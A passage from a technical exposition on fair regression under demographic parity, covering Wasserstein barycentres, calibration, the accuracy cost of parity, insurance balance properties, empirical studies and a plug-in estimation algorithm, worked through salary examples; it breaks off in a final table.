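In the example, among the people who get 50, the density is $0.20/0.22$ for the 22% in North and $-0.20/0.18$ for the 18% in South, so their contributions of $0.20$ and $-0.20$ cancel.

Substituting the definition of $\Delta$ turns the condition into $\mathbb{P}(S=1\mid f(X))=p_1$, which means that the people who get any particular prediction have the same mix of groups as the population. In the example, 40% of the population get a prediction of 50. Members of group 1 who get this prediction make up 24% of the population, or 60% of everyone who gets it. This version applies unchanged to any number of groups. The density itself is more useful for finding the most accurate unaware predictor, which Divol and Gaucher find by solving a transport problem in $f^*$ and $\Delta$ together.

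Two papers on yes-or-no decisions also express parity as a cancellation. *FlipTest* (2019) uses an optimal transport map to pair each member of one group with a member of another group of the same size. A flip is a pair in which one person gets a yes and the other a no. The classifier satisfies parity on these people if and only if there are as many flips in one direction as in the other, because pairs who both get a yes add equally to both groups' totals. The proof works for any one-to-one pairing, optimal or not. Parity doesn't limit the number of flips, since a hundred in each direction satisfy it as well as none do.

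*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) varies the composition of the population instead. If group 1 makes up a share $\pi$ of the population and the groups receive a yes at rates $r_1$ and $r_2$, the overall rate is $r_2+\pi(r_1-r_2)$, which is constant in $\pi$ exactly when $r_1=r_2$. The same formula holds for the share of people whose predictions fall in any given set, so the result extends to regression. If group 1's share of applicants falls from 60% to 40% and the applicants within each group remain similar, a fair model's overall distribution of predicted salaries stays the same.

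### Rank-wise balance

Parity balance concerns only the final predictions, whatever the original ones were. Rank-wise balance concerns the changes. In the aware setting, the most accurate fair predictor $g^*$ gives everyone at within-group rank $u$ the weighted average $Q^*(u)=\sum_s p_sQ_s(u)$. It follows at once that

$$\sum_s p_s\big(Q^*(u)-Q_s(u)\big)=0.$$

In the running example, with $N(50,10^2)$ for group A (60% of the population) and $N(40,5^2)$ for group B, the pair at rank 0.84 moves from 60 and 45 to 54. The weighted changes are

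$$0.6\,(54-60)+0.4\,(54-45)=-3.6+3.6=0.$$

If three people at this rank are from A and two are from B, the predicted salaries fall by 6 for each person from A and rise by 9 for each person from B, so an employer who pays them still spends 270 in total.

Chzhen and colleagues do a similar calculation with one person from each group and find that the correction does change the total salary cost. The two candidates cost 105 before the correction and 108 after it. In general, the extra cost is the majority's share minus the minority's, multiplied by how much more the majority earns at that rank, here $0.2\times 15 = 3$. The minority's gains count for more in this calculation because the minority makes up a larger proportion of the pair than of the population. Near the bottom, where B has the higher salaries, the correction lowers the cost. When A's 25 and B's 27.5 both become 26, the pair costs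 0.5 less. Rank-wise balance thus holds for the population whose shares were used in the formula. An employer whose staff is half A and half B would pay more at most ranks after the correction.

$Q^*(u)$ is also the common prediction with the lowest squared error at rank $u$, so a nonzero sum of weighted changes means an avoidable loss of accuracy. The barycentre with equal weights gives the pair at rank 0.84 a prediction of 52.5. The weighted changes then sum to $0.6\times(-7.5)+0.4\times 7.5=-1.5$, so 52.5 is 1.5 too low for this population.

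Rank-wise balance cannot serve as a test of fairness, because the original predictions satisfy it with changes that are all zero. The changes also sum to zero if everyone moves only halfway to $g^*$, which takes the pair to 57 and 49.5 and leaves half the gap between them. If predictions have no atoms, rank-wise balance determines the predictor when combined with parity and within-group order. A fair predictor that never reverses the order within a group must then give everyone at rank $u$ in their group the same prediction, and rank-wise balance requires that prediction to be $Q^*(u)$.

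*Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) uses "balance" more loosely. It calls the barycentre the common distribution that "best balances the group-specific losses", meaning the one that minimises their weighted total. The losses can still be unequal. At rank 0.84, for example, B's prediction moves by 9 and A's by 6.

### Overall balance and the actuarial balance property

A predictor $g$ has overall balance when its average equals the average outcome, $\mathbb{E}[g]=\mathbb{E}[Y]$. Rank-wise balance implies overall balance, because changes that sum to zero at every rank also sum to zero over the whole population. In the running example, the average is 46 before and after the correction. Overall balance holds for $f^*$ in every population, because $f^*$ predicts the average outcome for each kind of person, and the average of those predictions over the population is the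 overall average. A predictor can therefore have overall balance with any degree of unfairness.

Parity does not imply overall balance either. The fair rule for the five districts predicts 50 for 40% of the population, 40 for another 30%, and 30 for the remaining 30%. The average prediction is therefore 41, while the average salary is 41.4. Adding 0.4 to every prediction restores overall balance, preserves parity, and lowers the squared error by $0.4^2$.

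Actuaries, who set insurance prices, call overall balance the "balance property". It matters to insurers because premiums that are too low on average will not cover claims. Charpentier, Hu and Ratz (2023), in *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters*, define the property exactly as above, with $Y$ as a policyholder's annual loss, and remark that it does not limit discrimination between groups.

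*The Balance Property* (Wüthrich, 2026) defines balance for a fitted model and the data used to fit it. Total predicted losses must equal total observed losses, with each policy weighted by, for instance, its length of cover. This differs from the population version, because a model can match the total claims in its own data and still be wrong on average about next year's. Ordinary linear regression with an intercept has the property automatically. So do other generalized linear models, which apply a fixed function to a weighted sum of the features, if they are fitted by maximum likelihood and the function is the "canonical" one for the assumed distribution of losses. In other cases, actuaries have to correct the fit, probably most often by shifting the intercept until the totals agree. Wüthrich proves that fitting all the coefficients together under the balance constraint is at least as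 precise in large samples.

Shifting the intercept applies the same strictly increasing function to everyone's prediction, so two groups have the same distribution of predictions after the shift exactly when they had the same distribution before it. An actuary can therefore restore the balance property without creating or destroying parity.

Charpentier and colleagues also prove that the barycentre correction preserves the balance property. When the groups are weighted by their population shares, the barycentre has the same average as the original predictions. The corrected predictions therefore have the right average only if the original ones do. If a machine-learning model overestimates claims by 5% on average, its corrected predictions will too.

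A simpler alternative to the barycentre is to scale each group's predictions so that their averages match. In data on 12,437 drivers, the chance of a claim was 8.94% for men, 8.20% for women and 8.67% overall. An insurer could therefore raise every woman's premium by almost 6% and cut every man's by 3%. Both groups would then have the same average, and overall balance would hold, but their distributions could still differ in shape. In the running example, this scaling multiplies A's predictions by 0.92 and B's by 1.15. Both averages become 46, but the standard deviations are 9.2 and 5.75, so A still has more people at both extremes.

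### Why the best fair predictor is calibrated

A predictor is calibrated if the average outcome among people who get a certain prediction equals that prediction, or $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid g]=g$. Calibration implies overall balance, because averaging over all predictions gives $\mathbb{E}[g]=\mathbb{E}[Y]$, a step that *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses in one of its proofs. Overall balance does not imply calibration, since an insurer can collect the right total even if customers who pay 300 euros and customers who pay 500 both cost 400 on average. In *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*, Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin (2026) call calibration "autocalibration" and value it because each set of customers with the same premium then pays for its own claims on average.

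The most accurate fair predictor is always calibrated. To see this, take any fair predictor $f$ and replace each prediction with the average outcome of the people who get it. Call the new predictor $h=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f]$. It depends on a person only through $f$. Since $f$ is independent of group, so is every function of $f$, and $h$ is therefore fair. It is also at least as accurate, because

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-f)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(Y-h)^2]+\mathbb{E}[(h-f)^2].$$

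If $f$ is not calibrated, the last term is positive and $h$ is strictly more accurate, so an uncalibrated fair predictor cannot be the most accurate one. This argument does not use optimal transport. It works for any number of groups and in the unaware setting too, since $h$ uses only information that $f$ already used.

In the district example, people with a prediction of 50 earn 51 on average, those with 40 earn 38, and those with 30 earn 32. Changing the predictions to these averages lowers the squared error by $0.4\times1+0.3\times4+0.3\times4=2.8$. No other fair rule with a single prediction for each district does better, because fairness requires North and South to share one prediction and East and West to share another, and the best shared prediction is the average.

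For $g^*$, calibration and rank-wise balance are the same equality. In the running example, the people predicted to earn 54 are the members of both groups at rank 0.84. 60% of them come from A and earn 60 on average, and 40% come from B and earn 45, so their overall average is 54. The prediction matches this overall average but is 6 too low on average for the members of A and 9 too high for those of B. Calibration within every group, which Denuit and colleagues call multicalibration, can hold together with parity only if the groups have equal average outcomes.

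### Which conditions together identify the optimum

Calibration and parity alone do not determine the best predictor. Predicting the overall average of 46 for everyone satisfies both without using anyone's features.

Fair and calibrated predictors that do use the features can also be poor. In the running example, suppose we match people at rank $u$ in A with people at rank $1-u$ in B, and predict the weighted average of their salaries. A member of A who is $z$ standard deviations above the mean then gets

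$$0.6\,(50+10z)+0.4\,(40-5z)=46+4z,$$

and so does a member of B who is $z$ standard deviations below the mean. The predictions follow $N(46,4^2)$ in both groups, so they satisfy parity, and they are calibrated by construction. But this predictor reverses the order within B, where someone whose salary should be 45 gets 42 and someone whose salary should be 35 gets 50.

Another option is to split each group at its median and predict the average outcome for each half. The upper halves get about 52.4 and the lower halves 39.6. This is fair and calibrated, and it never puts a person above someone in the same group with a higher original prediction. However, it discards all differences within each half.

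Calibrated predictors are easy to compare, because their squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-g)^2]=\mathrm{Var}(Y)-\mathrm{Var}(g).$$

The most accurate fair and calibrated predictor is therefore the one whose predictions vary most. Their standard deviation is 8 for $g^*$, about 6.4 for the median split, 4 for the reversed matching and 0 for the constant. The squared errors of the last three exceed that of $g^*$ by about 23, 48 and 64. The formula applies only to calibrated predictors, since exaggerating predictions can also increase their variance.

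The table compares these predictors with several others for the running example. The first two numeric columns give the predictions for the pair at rank 0.84, originally 60 and 45.

| Predictor | A's 60 becomes | B's 45 becomes | Parity | Rank-wise balance | Overall balance | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original $f^*$ | 60 | 45 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Scaling to equal averages | 55.2 | 51.8 | no | no | yes | no |
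| Everyone on B's distribution | 45 | 45 | yes | no | no | no |
| Barycentre with equal weights | 52.5 | 52.5 | yes | no | no | no |
| Constant 46 | 46 | 46 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Reversed matching | 50 | 42 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Median split | 52.4 | 52.4 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Best fair predictor $g^*$ | 54 | 54 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Adding strict within-group order rules out all the calibrated alternatives. Under this condition, within each group, a higher original prediction leads to a higher new one, and equal original predictions lead to equal new ones. The constant and the median split fail it because they give the same new prediction to people with different original predictions. The reversed matching fails it in group B.

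In the aware setting, if the groups' $f^*$ distributions have no atoms, $g^*$ is the only predictor that satisfies parity, calibration and strict within-group order. Under strict order, each person has the same within-group rank before and after the correction. Under parity, a given prediction has the same rank $u$ in every group. The people who get that prediction are therefore those who were originally at rank $u$, with the groups in their population proportions. Calibration requires the prediction to equal their average outcome, $\sum_s p_sQ_s(u)$, which is the formula for $g^*$.

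## What demographic parity costs in accuracy, and who bears it

The price of fairness is the increase in expected squared error when the most accurate fair predictor $g^*$ replaces the most accurate predictor $f^*$. In the aware setting, the 2020 theorem expresses this increase through distances between distributions, so an organisation can calculate it from its original predictions before changing any of them. The increase is different for a model that may not use the protected attribute, because its $f^*$ is different.

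### The price formula

By the decomposition of squared error, the price is the mean squared distance between $g^*$ and $f^*$, which the theorem gives as

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-g^*)^2]-\mathbb{E}[(Y-f^*)^2]=\sum_s p_s\,W_2^2(\nu_s,\nu^*).$$

For two groups the formula becomes simpler. The fair prediction at rank $u$ is $p_1Q_1(u)+p_2Q_2(u)$. It lies $p_2|Q_1(u)-Q_2(u)|$ away from group 1's original prediction and $p_1|Q_1(u)-Q_2(u)|$ away from group 2's. Squaring these distances and averaging over ranks gives a cost of $p_2^2W_2^2$ in group 1 and $p_1^2W_2^2$ in group 2, where $W_2$ is the distance between the two groups' original distributions. The price is the average of the two costs, weighted by group size:

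$$p_1\,p_2^2W_2^2+p_2\,p_1^2W_2^2=p_1p_2W_2^2.$$

In the running example, the groups make up 60% and 40% of the population and $W_2^2$ is 125, so demographic parity adds $0.24\times125=30$ to the expected squared error. If actual salaries scatter around $f^*$ with a variance of 90, the error rises from 90 to 120.

The rise of 30 does not depend on the noise, but the percentage rise falls from a third when the noise variance is 90 to about 3% when it is 900. Some papers report accuracy as $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions account for. In the example, the outcomes have a variance of 184, and $R^2$ falls from 0.51 to 0.35.

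Of the increase of 30 in mean squared error, the difference between the groups' averages accounts for $0.24\times100=24$, and the difference between their spreads accounts for the other 6. Within each group, $f^*$ has the same average as the outcomes, so the increase is at least $p_1p_2$ times the squared gap between the groups' average outcomes, whatever features the model uses. This lower bound can be calculated from the outcomes and group labels without training a model. With more than two groups, the increase is the sum of $p_sp_tW_2^2(\nu_s,\nu_t)$ over all pairs of groups.

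Chzhen and Schreuder measure the unfairness of $f^*$ by the right-hand side of the formula for lost accuracy, so unfairness and lost accuracy have the same units. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is not in those units. In the earlier case of two groups whose predictions differ by one euro, it is at its maximum, yet removing the gap adds at most a quarter of a squared euro to the error.

### How the price divides between groups

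Demographic parity adds $0.4^2\times125=20$ to the expected squared error for members of A and $0.6^2\times125=45$ for members of B. With the same noise in both groups, A's error rises from 90 to 110 and B's from 90 to 135. B's error rises more because the barycentre lies closer to A, the larger group.

The imbalance grows quickly as the minority shrinks. If B made up only 10% of the population, the loss in accuracy would be 1.25 for members of A and about 101 for members of B. The average loss across the population would be only 11.25, so it would look better even as B's predictions became much less accurate. For this reason, Zhao warns against judging a fair predictor by its overall error.

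A group can gain money even when its predictions become less accurate. In the running example, B's average prediction rises from 40 to 46 and A's falls from 50 to 46. If an employer pays the predicted salary, B gains on average, although its predictions are now further from the market salary. If a bank uses the prediction to decide how much to lend, an overestimate may leave a member of B with a debt too large to repay.

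With more than two groups, a group's distance from the barycentre matters as well as its size. Wang, Zhang and Wong simulated three groups in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*. The groups make up 20%, 30% and 50% of the population and have average outcomes of 1, 3 and 5. Their distributions of $f^*$ have the same shape, so the barycentre has that shape too, with an average of 3.6. The groups move by 2.6, 0.6 and 1.4. The middle group moves least, although it is smaller than the third, because it starts near the barycentre.

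The same simulation gives a check on the price formula, which predicts

$$0.2\times2.6^2+0.3\times0.6^2+0.5\times1.4^2=2.44.$$

On test data, the squared error was 3.67 under exact parity and 1.14 when the constraint allowed the full original gap. The difference is 2.53, close to the prediction.

### Equalising the cost

When the model may use the protected attribute, giving two groups equal weights in the barycentre raises their mean squared error by the same amount. Each group's predictions move half the distance between the groups, which adds $125/4=31.25$ to its error. In the running example, the overall increase is only 1.25 larger than it would be if the groups were weighted by size. With a minority of 10%, equal weights would raise the overall increase from 11.25 to 31.25.

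Chzhen and Schreuder equalise the loss of accuracy without using the attribute. The predictors in their fair unaware family give people at the same rank $u$ in $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ the same prediction $Q(u)$. To equalise the loss, they set $Q(u)$ to the unweighted average of the two original predictions at that rank.

In the earlier example of five districts, this rule pairs North (60) with South (40) and predicts 50 for both. It pairs East (45) with West (30) and predicts 37.5, and it leaves Centre at 32. In each group, 40% of people live in North or South, where the prediction moves by 10, and 30% live in East or West, where it moves by 7.5. The average squared change is therefore about 56.9 in both groups.

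As Divol and Gaucher note, the inventors of this rule did not claim that it has the lowest possible error, and in the district example it does not. The best fair rule predicts 51, 38 and 32, with a cost of 52.6 for group 1, 62.1 for group 2 and 56.4 overall. Equalizing the costs therefore adds about 0.5 to the overall error. It also equalizes only the distance from $f^*$, so the groups' total errors still differ if salaries are noisier in one group.

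Chzhen and Schreuder consider the rule unsuitable for real decisions because it in effect guesses each person's group from the other features. In the example, Group 2 is the lower-paid group, with an average salary of 38.1 against 43.6. Yet the rule lowers the prediction from 60 to 50 for the tenth of its members who live in North, because it treats them like the majority of North's residents. It also lowers the prediction from 45 to 37.5 for the tenth who live in East. The best fair rule lowers the predictions of the same people. Chzhen and Schreuder propose letting the model use the group attribute so that it doesn't have to guess.

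### Lower bounds from the outcomes

The price formula requires the distributions of $f^*$ and applies to squared error. Zhao derived a bound that needs only the distribution of outcomes in each group. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be a fair predictor's root-mean-square errors in the two groups. Then

$$e_1+e_2\ \ge\ W_2(Y_1,Y_2),$$

where $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ stand for the groups' outcome distributions. The proof follows a path from group 1's outcomes to group 1's predictions, then to group 2's predictions, and finally to group 2's outcomes. By the triangle inequality, this path is at least as long as the direct distance between the outcomes. The middle step has length zero under parity. Each of the other steps is at most that group's error, because pairing each person's prediction with their outcome is one possible coupling. The same argument works for mean absolute error with the Wasserstein-1 distance,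 and for higher powers of the error. For mean absolute error, it implies that the two groups' errors add up to at least the gap between their average outcomes.

The bound is exact when there is no noise and the model may use the attribute. In the running example without noise, the distance is 11.2, and the errors of $g^*$ are 4.5 in A and 6.7 in B. Equal weights give an error of 5.6 in each group, and moving B all the way to A's distribution gives 0 in A and 11.2 in B. These three choices of common distribution all give a total error of 11.2, but they divide it differently between the groups.

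Zhao suggests replacing overall error with the unweighted average of the two groups' errors, so that a small group counts as much as a large one. But with root-mean-square errors and no noise, that average is 5.6 in all three cases, so it cannot distinguish an equal split from one where B bears all the error. The average of the squared errors does distinguish them, because it is 31.25 for the equal split and 62.5 when only B moves.

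The bound becomes weak with realistic noise. If salaries are normally distributed around $f^*$ with a variance of 90, the distance between the outcome distributions is about 10.5. Even the unfair $f^*$ has errors of 9.5 in each group, or 19 in total, so the bound no longer implies that fairness adds any error. Zhao's version for noisy data bounds the increase in error over the best possible predictor, but it subtracts twice the sum of the unavoidable errors. In the example this gives $11.2-37.9$, which is negative, so the bound is uninformative.

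In another version, the root-mean-square error for the whole population is at least the smaller group's share times the distance. Without noise, that implies a squared error of at least 20 in the running example, where the true minimum is 30. For a minority of 10%, it implies at least 1.25, where the true minimum is 11.25. These bounds are most useful for loss functions that have no exact formula for the accuracy lost to parity, and for outcomes that the features predict well.

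### The experiments of 2020

Chzhen and colleagues tested the barycentre correction on five data sets:

- CRIME has 1,994 US communities, with the rate of violent crime as the outcome and two groups defined by the Black share of the population.
- LAW has 20,649 law students, with grades as the outcome and race as the attribute.
- NLSY comes from a US survey of young people, again with grades and race.
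- STUD has 649 pupils at two Portuguese schools, with final grades and gender.
- UNIV has 5,000 students at one university, with first-semester grades and gender.

They split each data set at random into 70% for training and 30% for testing, repeated this 30 times and averaged the results. The table gives their figures for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The percentages compare the corrected forest with the fair method of Agarwal and colleagues, then with the unconstrained forest. The last two columns give the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance for the unconstrained and corrected forests.

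| Data set | Squared error, unconstrained | Squared error, Agarwal and colleagues | Squared error, barycentre | Rise over Agarwal and colleagues | Rise over unconstrained | KS before | KS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRIME | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.033 | 14% | 65% | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| LAW | 0.046 | 0.050 | 0.064 | 28% | 39% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| NLSY | 0.055 | 0.065 | 0.070 | 8% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.03 |
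| STUD | 3.59 | 3.87 | 4.18 | 8% | 16% | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| UNIV | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.49 | 6% | 14% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The paper's headline result is that, with random forests, its correction loses about 12% in accuracy on average and gains about 53% in fairness relative to the method of Agarwal and colleagues, which already gives up some accuracy for fairness. Compared with the unconstrained forest, the correction raises squared error by about 32% on average. Across all fifteen combinations of model and data set, including those with linear and kernel regression, the increase ranges from 14% to 65%.

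The gap between the groups' average outcomes explains most of the largest measured rise in error, which was 0.013 on CRIME. The two groups in that dataset are almost equal in size, and their average crime rates are 0.35 and 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Exact parity must therefore add at least $0.25\times0.22^2\approx0.012$ to the error of $f^*$.

The rise of 0.018 on LAW is harder to explain. If parity alone caused it, $W_2$ would have to be at least 0.27, because $p_1p_2$ is at most a quarter. Predictions at the same rank in the two groups would then differ by more than a quarter of the grade scale in root mean square, which would be extraordinary for two distributions with a KS distance of 0.11. Much of the rise probably has other causes, such as errors in estimating the correction or the procedure for choosing model settings, which accepted settings with up to 10% more error if they were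 fairer.

Some of the fairness figures also look too good. Each STUD test set has about 195 pupils. In samples that small, even an exactly fair predictor would have an average KS distance of about 0.12 by chance. The table lists 0.02, possibly because the ranks were computed partly from the test pupils' data. The figure of 0.08 for CRIME is about what chance alone would produce.

A fairness constraint can reduce the error of a model that is far from optimal. Zhao trained a neural network on law-school data and added a penalty on the Wasserstein distance between the groups' internal representations. Without the penalty, the error was 0.034 and the KS distance was 0.30. A moderate penalty lowered them to 0.030 and 0.12, and a strong one gave 0.035 and 0.05. Zhao suspects that the technique used to impose the penalty also reduced overfitting. This is consistent with the formula for the accuracy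 lost to demographic parity, which measures the loss relative to $f^*$ rather than to a trained model.

### Incomes in California

In October 2026, Wang, Zhang and Wong reported a much smaller loss of accuracy in a much larger study. They predicted the logarithm of personal income for 207,019 working adults in California, using data from the 2018 American Community Survey. Their model used nine features, including age, education, occupation, hours worked and sex. Race was not a feature, but it defined the groups for the correction. They trained the model on 40% of the records, used 30% to learn the correction and tested it on the rest.

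For two groups, White and non-White adults, $R^2$ was 0.5817 before the correction. Enforcing exact parity on the records used to learn the correction lowered $R^2$ by 0.0078, or 1.34%, and removed more than 90% of the gap between the groups in the test data. Squared error rose by about 1.9%, compared with 14% to 65% in the 2020 experiments. About a tenth of the loss in $R^2$ may be unrelated to fairness, because $R^2$ already drops by 0.0008 at the smallest adjustment tested, when the procedure starts replacing predictions with values looked up from estimated ranks.

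Demographic parity reduces accuracy only slightly here because the groups' predictions were close together compared with the overall spread of incomes. The Wasserstein distance between them was 0.19 on the logarithmic scale, so predicted incomes at the same rank differed by roughly 20%. The increase in mean squared error is 0.19 squared times at most a quarter, which is no more than 0.009, while the variance of log incomes is about 1. A 20% gap in predicted income may still matter a great deal to the people concerned, even though removing it adds little error.

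With three groups (White, Black and Asian adults), exact parity lowered $R^2$ by 0.0099, or 1.73%. The largest gap in the test data, between Black and Asian adults, fell from 0.279 to 0.082. White adults made up about three-quarters of the sample, and comparing each minority only with them would have missed this gap. All these figures come from a single random split of one state's data, and measuring squared error in dollars instead of logarithms could give different results.

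### If the recorded outcomes are biased

All the losses of accuracy described so far are measured against recorded outcomes. In the salary example, Chzhen and colleagues acknowledge that the market salary may itself be discriminatory. Critics can therefore object that part of the loss comes from not reproducing discrimination, and that the fair prediction may be closer to what people should have earned.

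A simple model shows when the objection succeeds. Suppose that A's recorded salaries are right, and that B's members should earn more than the records show. At each rank, a share $\lambda$ of the difference between B's salary and A's is due to bias. At rank 0.84, for example, the recorded salaries are 45 and 60. If $\lambda=1$, the member of B should earn 60, and if $\lambda=0.5$, the right salary is 52.5. Measured against the right salaries, replacing $f^*$ with $g^*$ changes the squared error by

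$$p_1p_2W_2^2\,(1-2\lambda).$$

If the records are accurate, $\lambda$ is zero and the correction raises the squared error by the full 30. If bias explains the whole difference, the correction lowers the squared error by 30, from 50 to 20. The correction leaves the squared error unchanged when bias explains exactly half the difference, whatever the sizes of the groups.

Even in the case most favourable to the objection, the barycentre is the wrong target. The remaining error of 20 arises because $g^*$ lowers A's correct predictions and raises B's by too little. Moving B to A's distribution would remove the error. The model also assumes that bias doesn't change the order within B. If employers underpaid only some members of B, such as mothers, a correction based on within-group ranks would still rank them too low.

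Research on yes-or-no decisions also found that the answer depends on conditions. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, assumed that the best possible classifier accepts the same share of both groups and is equally accurate in both. They then corrupted the disadvantaged group's training data by deleting some of its positive examples, relabelling some as negative, or doing both.

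In one of their cases, the best classifier accepts 18 of 36 people in each group, and a third of those it accepts and a third of those it rejects turn out differently from its prediction. Of the 18 accepted members of the disadvantaged group, 12 are positive and 6 negative. If two-thirds of the group's positive examples go missing, 4 positives and 6 negatives remain among those accepted, so a learner that only minimises error will reject them all.

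Blum and Stangl proved that a constraint called equal opportunity, which requires equal acceptance rates among people with positive outcomes, recovers the best classifier under a wide range of such biases, provided the labels are not too noisy and the unaffected group is large enough. Demographic parity recovers it in fewer cases. In the example, the best classifier accepts 10 of the disadvantaged group's 24 remaining members, or 42%, compared with 50% of the other group. It therefore violates parity on the corrupted data, and a learner constrained to satisfy parity there cannot find it. If the bias only changes labels and removes nobody from the data, the best classifier does satisfy parity, though another classifier that satisfies it may still look more accurate on the biased labels.

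Zhao points out that such results do not contradict the lower bounds, which make no assumption about how the data were generated. The gain in accuracy comes from the added assumption that the groups do not truly differ. Blum and Stangl concede that this may be unrealistic in some settings, but they point to offences that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) makes a similar assumption. It treats the recorded labels as a distorted version of labels that satisfy demographic parity, derives a formula for the undistorted labels, and uses it to reweight the training data.

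Data can sometimes be evidence against this assumption. *How to be fair?* (2024) considers a world that satisfies parity but whose records are distorted by biased labelling, and derives inequalities that the observed frequencies must then satisfy. One of two example data sets is unlikely to have arisen this way, while the other could have. But data that satisfy the inequalities may also accurately record a real difference, so evidence about $\lambda$ has to come from outside the data set, such as from studies of how employers set pay.

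## Estimating the fair predictor from data, with its guarantees

The formula for $g^*$ contains the regression function $f^*$, the groups' distribution and quantile functions, and their population shares. An organisation knows none of these exactly, so Chzhen and colleagues estimate each one from data and insert the estimates into the formula, which statisticians call a plug-in approach. They prove that the resulting predictions come close to demographic parity for any model and any population. Their proof that the predictions also come close to $g^*$ requires an accurate model and some assumptions about the population.

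### The algorithm

The algorithm starts from a base model $\hat f$, which can be any regression model. Training it requires records with known outcomes. The later steps use only its predictions, so a lender can estimate the ranks from predictions for this month's applicants without waiting, possibly for years, to learn how much of their loans they repay.

1. Take a sample of $N_s$ people from each group $s$ and split it into two halves.
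2. Compute the base model's prediction for everyone in the sample, and add to each a tiny random number between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$.
3. Sort each half. One half becomes the group's rank list and the other its value list.
4. For a new person in group $s$, add a tiny random number to the base prediction and find the share of the group's rank list that lies at or below the result. This is the person's estimated within-group rank.
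5. Look up the value at that rank in every group's value list, and average these values, weighting each by the group's estimated population share $\hat p_s$.

In symbols, the estimate is

$$\hat g(x,s)=\sum_{s'}\hat p_{s'}\,\hat Q_{s'}\big(\hat F_s(\hat f(x,s)+\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $\hat F_s$ comes from the rank list, $\hat Q_{s'}$ from the value lists, and $\varepsilon$ is the tiny random number.

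Sorting happens once for each group and takes time proportional to $N_s\log N_s$. Finding a new person's rank then takes about $\log_2 N_s$ comparisons, or 19 for a list of 500,000 people. A reviewer of the conference paper by Chzhen and colleagues objected that the method doesn't scale to a large number of groups. The computing time is still modest with many groups, but every group needs its own lists, and dividing the same population into more groups makes those lists shorter.

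The people on the lists should not be people whose records were used to train the model. A flexible model partly memorises its training data, so its predictions for those people tend to be more spread out than its predictions for new people. If they were on the lists, new people would get ranks too close to the middle, possibly by different amounts in different groups. An organisation that has only labelled records can keep some of them out of training and use them for the lists, ignoring their outcomes.

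Random tie-breaking numbers of any size preserve parity if they come from a continuous distribution, but large ones would scramble the ranks and reduce accuracy. Each new case gets a fresh draw, so a person with a tied prediction who applies twice could get two different answers unless the organisation stores the draw.

Le Gouic and colleagues proposed a similar procedure for a fixed batch of people. It puts everyone in the batch, whether or not their outcome is known, into one list per group, and then forms the teams described earlier. This avoids splitting the data but defines predictions only for people in the batch. They also noted that inserting estimated distribution and quantile functions into the formula gives predictions for new people.

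### A run with eight people per group

Suppose groups A and B again make up 60% and 40% of the population, and we have eight unlabelled people from each. The table shows their base predictions after splitting and sorting, without the tiny random numbers. The last column is 0.6 times A's value plus 0.4 times B's.

| Place | A's rank list | B's rank list | A's value list | B's value list | Fair prediction |
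|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 34 | 39 | 35 | 37.4 |
| 2 | 48 | 38 | 47 | 39 | 43.8 |
| 3 | 53 | 41 | 52 | 42 | 48.0 |
| 4 | 61 | 46 | 63 | 45 | 55.8 |

A new candidate from B has a base prediction of 43. Three of the four people on B's rank list are at or below 43, so the candidate's estimated rank is 0.75. The values at that rank are 52 in A and 42 in B, and the fair prediction is 48. A candidate from A with a base prediction of 55 also has three people on A's rank list at or below that value, so the fair prediction is again 48.

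If the base predictions follow $N(50,10^2)$ in A and $N(40,5^2)$ in B, as in the running example, the exact formula would give these two candidates 50.8 and 50. The estimates are too low by 2.8 and 2, partly because lists of four people allow only four different predictions. Anyone below everyone in the rank list has an estimated rank of 0 and gets the lowest prediction, 37.4, as does anyone in first place.

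### How close the predictions come to parity

A new member of group A and the four people on A's rank list all come from the same distribution, and the random numbers rule out ties, so the new person has a one-fifth probability of taking each of the five possible ranks. The same holds in B, whatever its predictions look like and however poor the base model is. The split into halves matters because it makes a new person's rank independent of the value lists. Conformal prediction, which puts guaranteed error ranges around any model's predictions, uses a similar argument.

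Let $N$ be the smaller of the two group samples, counting both halves. From this argument Chzhen and colleagues derive the bound

$$\sup_t\big|\mathbb P(\hat g\le t\mid S=s)-\mathbb P(\hat g\le t\mid S=s')\big|\le\frac{2}{N+2},$$

and they show that the left-hand side is zero when the two samples are equally large. With unequal samples, a small gap can remain because the estimated ranks move in larger steps in one group than in the other.

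The probabilities in this bound average over every data set that the organisation might have collected. In the example, 40% of each group gets the lowest prediction on average. But the organisation has only one set of lists. With the lists above, everyone in A below 48 and everyone in B below 38 gets the lowest prediction, which is 42% of A but only 34% of B. Another set of lists might err in the other direction, and the errors cancel in the average, but this doesn't help an applicant whose prediction comes from the lists actually in use.

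A further bound deals with the data set $\mathcal D$ in hand. It measures the violation for each data set separately and averages only afterwards:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sup_t\big|\mathbb P(\hat g\le t\mid S=s,\mathcal D)-\mathbb P(\hat g\le t\mid S=s',\mathcal D)\big|\Big]\le\frac{6}{\sqrt{N+1}}.$$

The quantity in brackets is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance between the groups' predictions. The proof uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how much a sample's distribution function can differ from the population's.

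Both bounds hold for every population and every base model, so they can be loose. For two samples of equal size, we can calculate the expected distance directly. The share of a group below a given place on its rank list behaves like an entry in a sorted list of random numbers between 0 and 1, so the KS distance is the largest gap between two such lists of $N/2$ numbers each. For large $N$, it averages about $1.7/\sqrt N$.

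| Smaller group sample $N$ | Bound when averaging over data sets first | Bound on the expected KS distance | Approximate expected KS distance, equal samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
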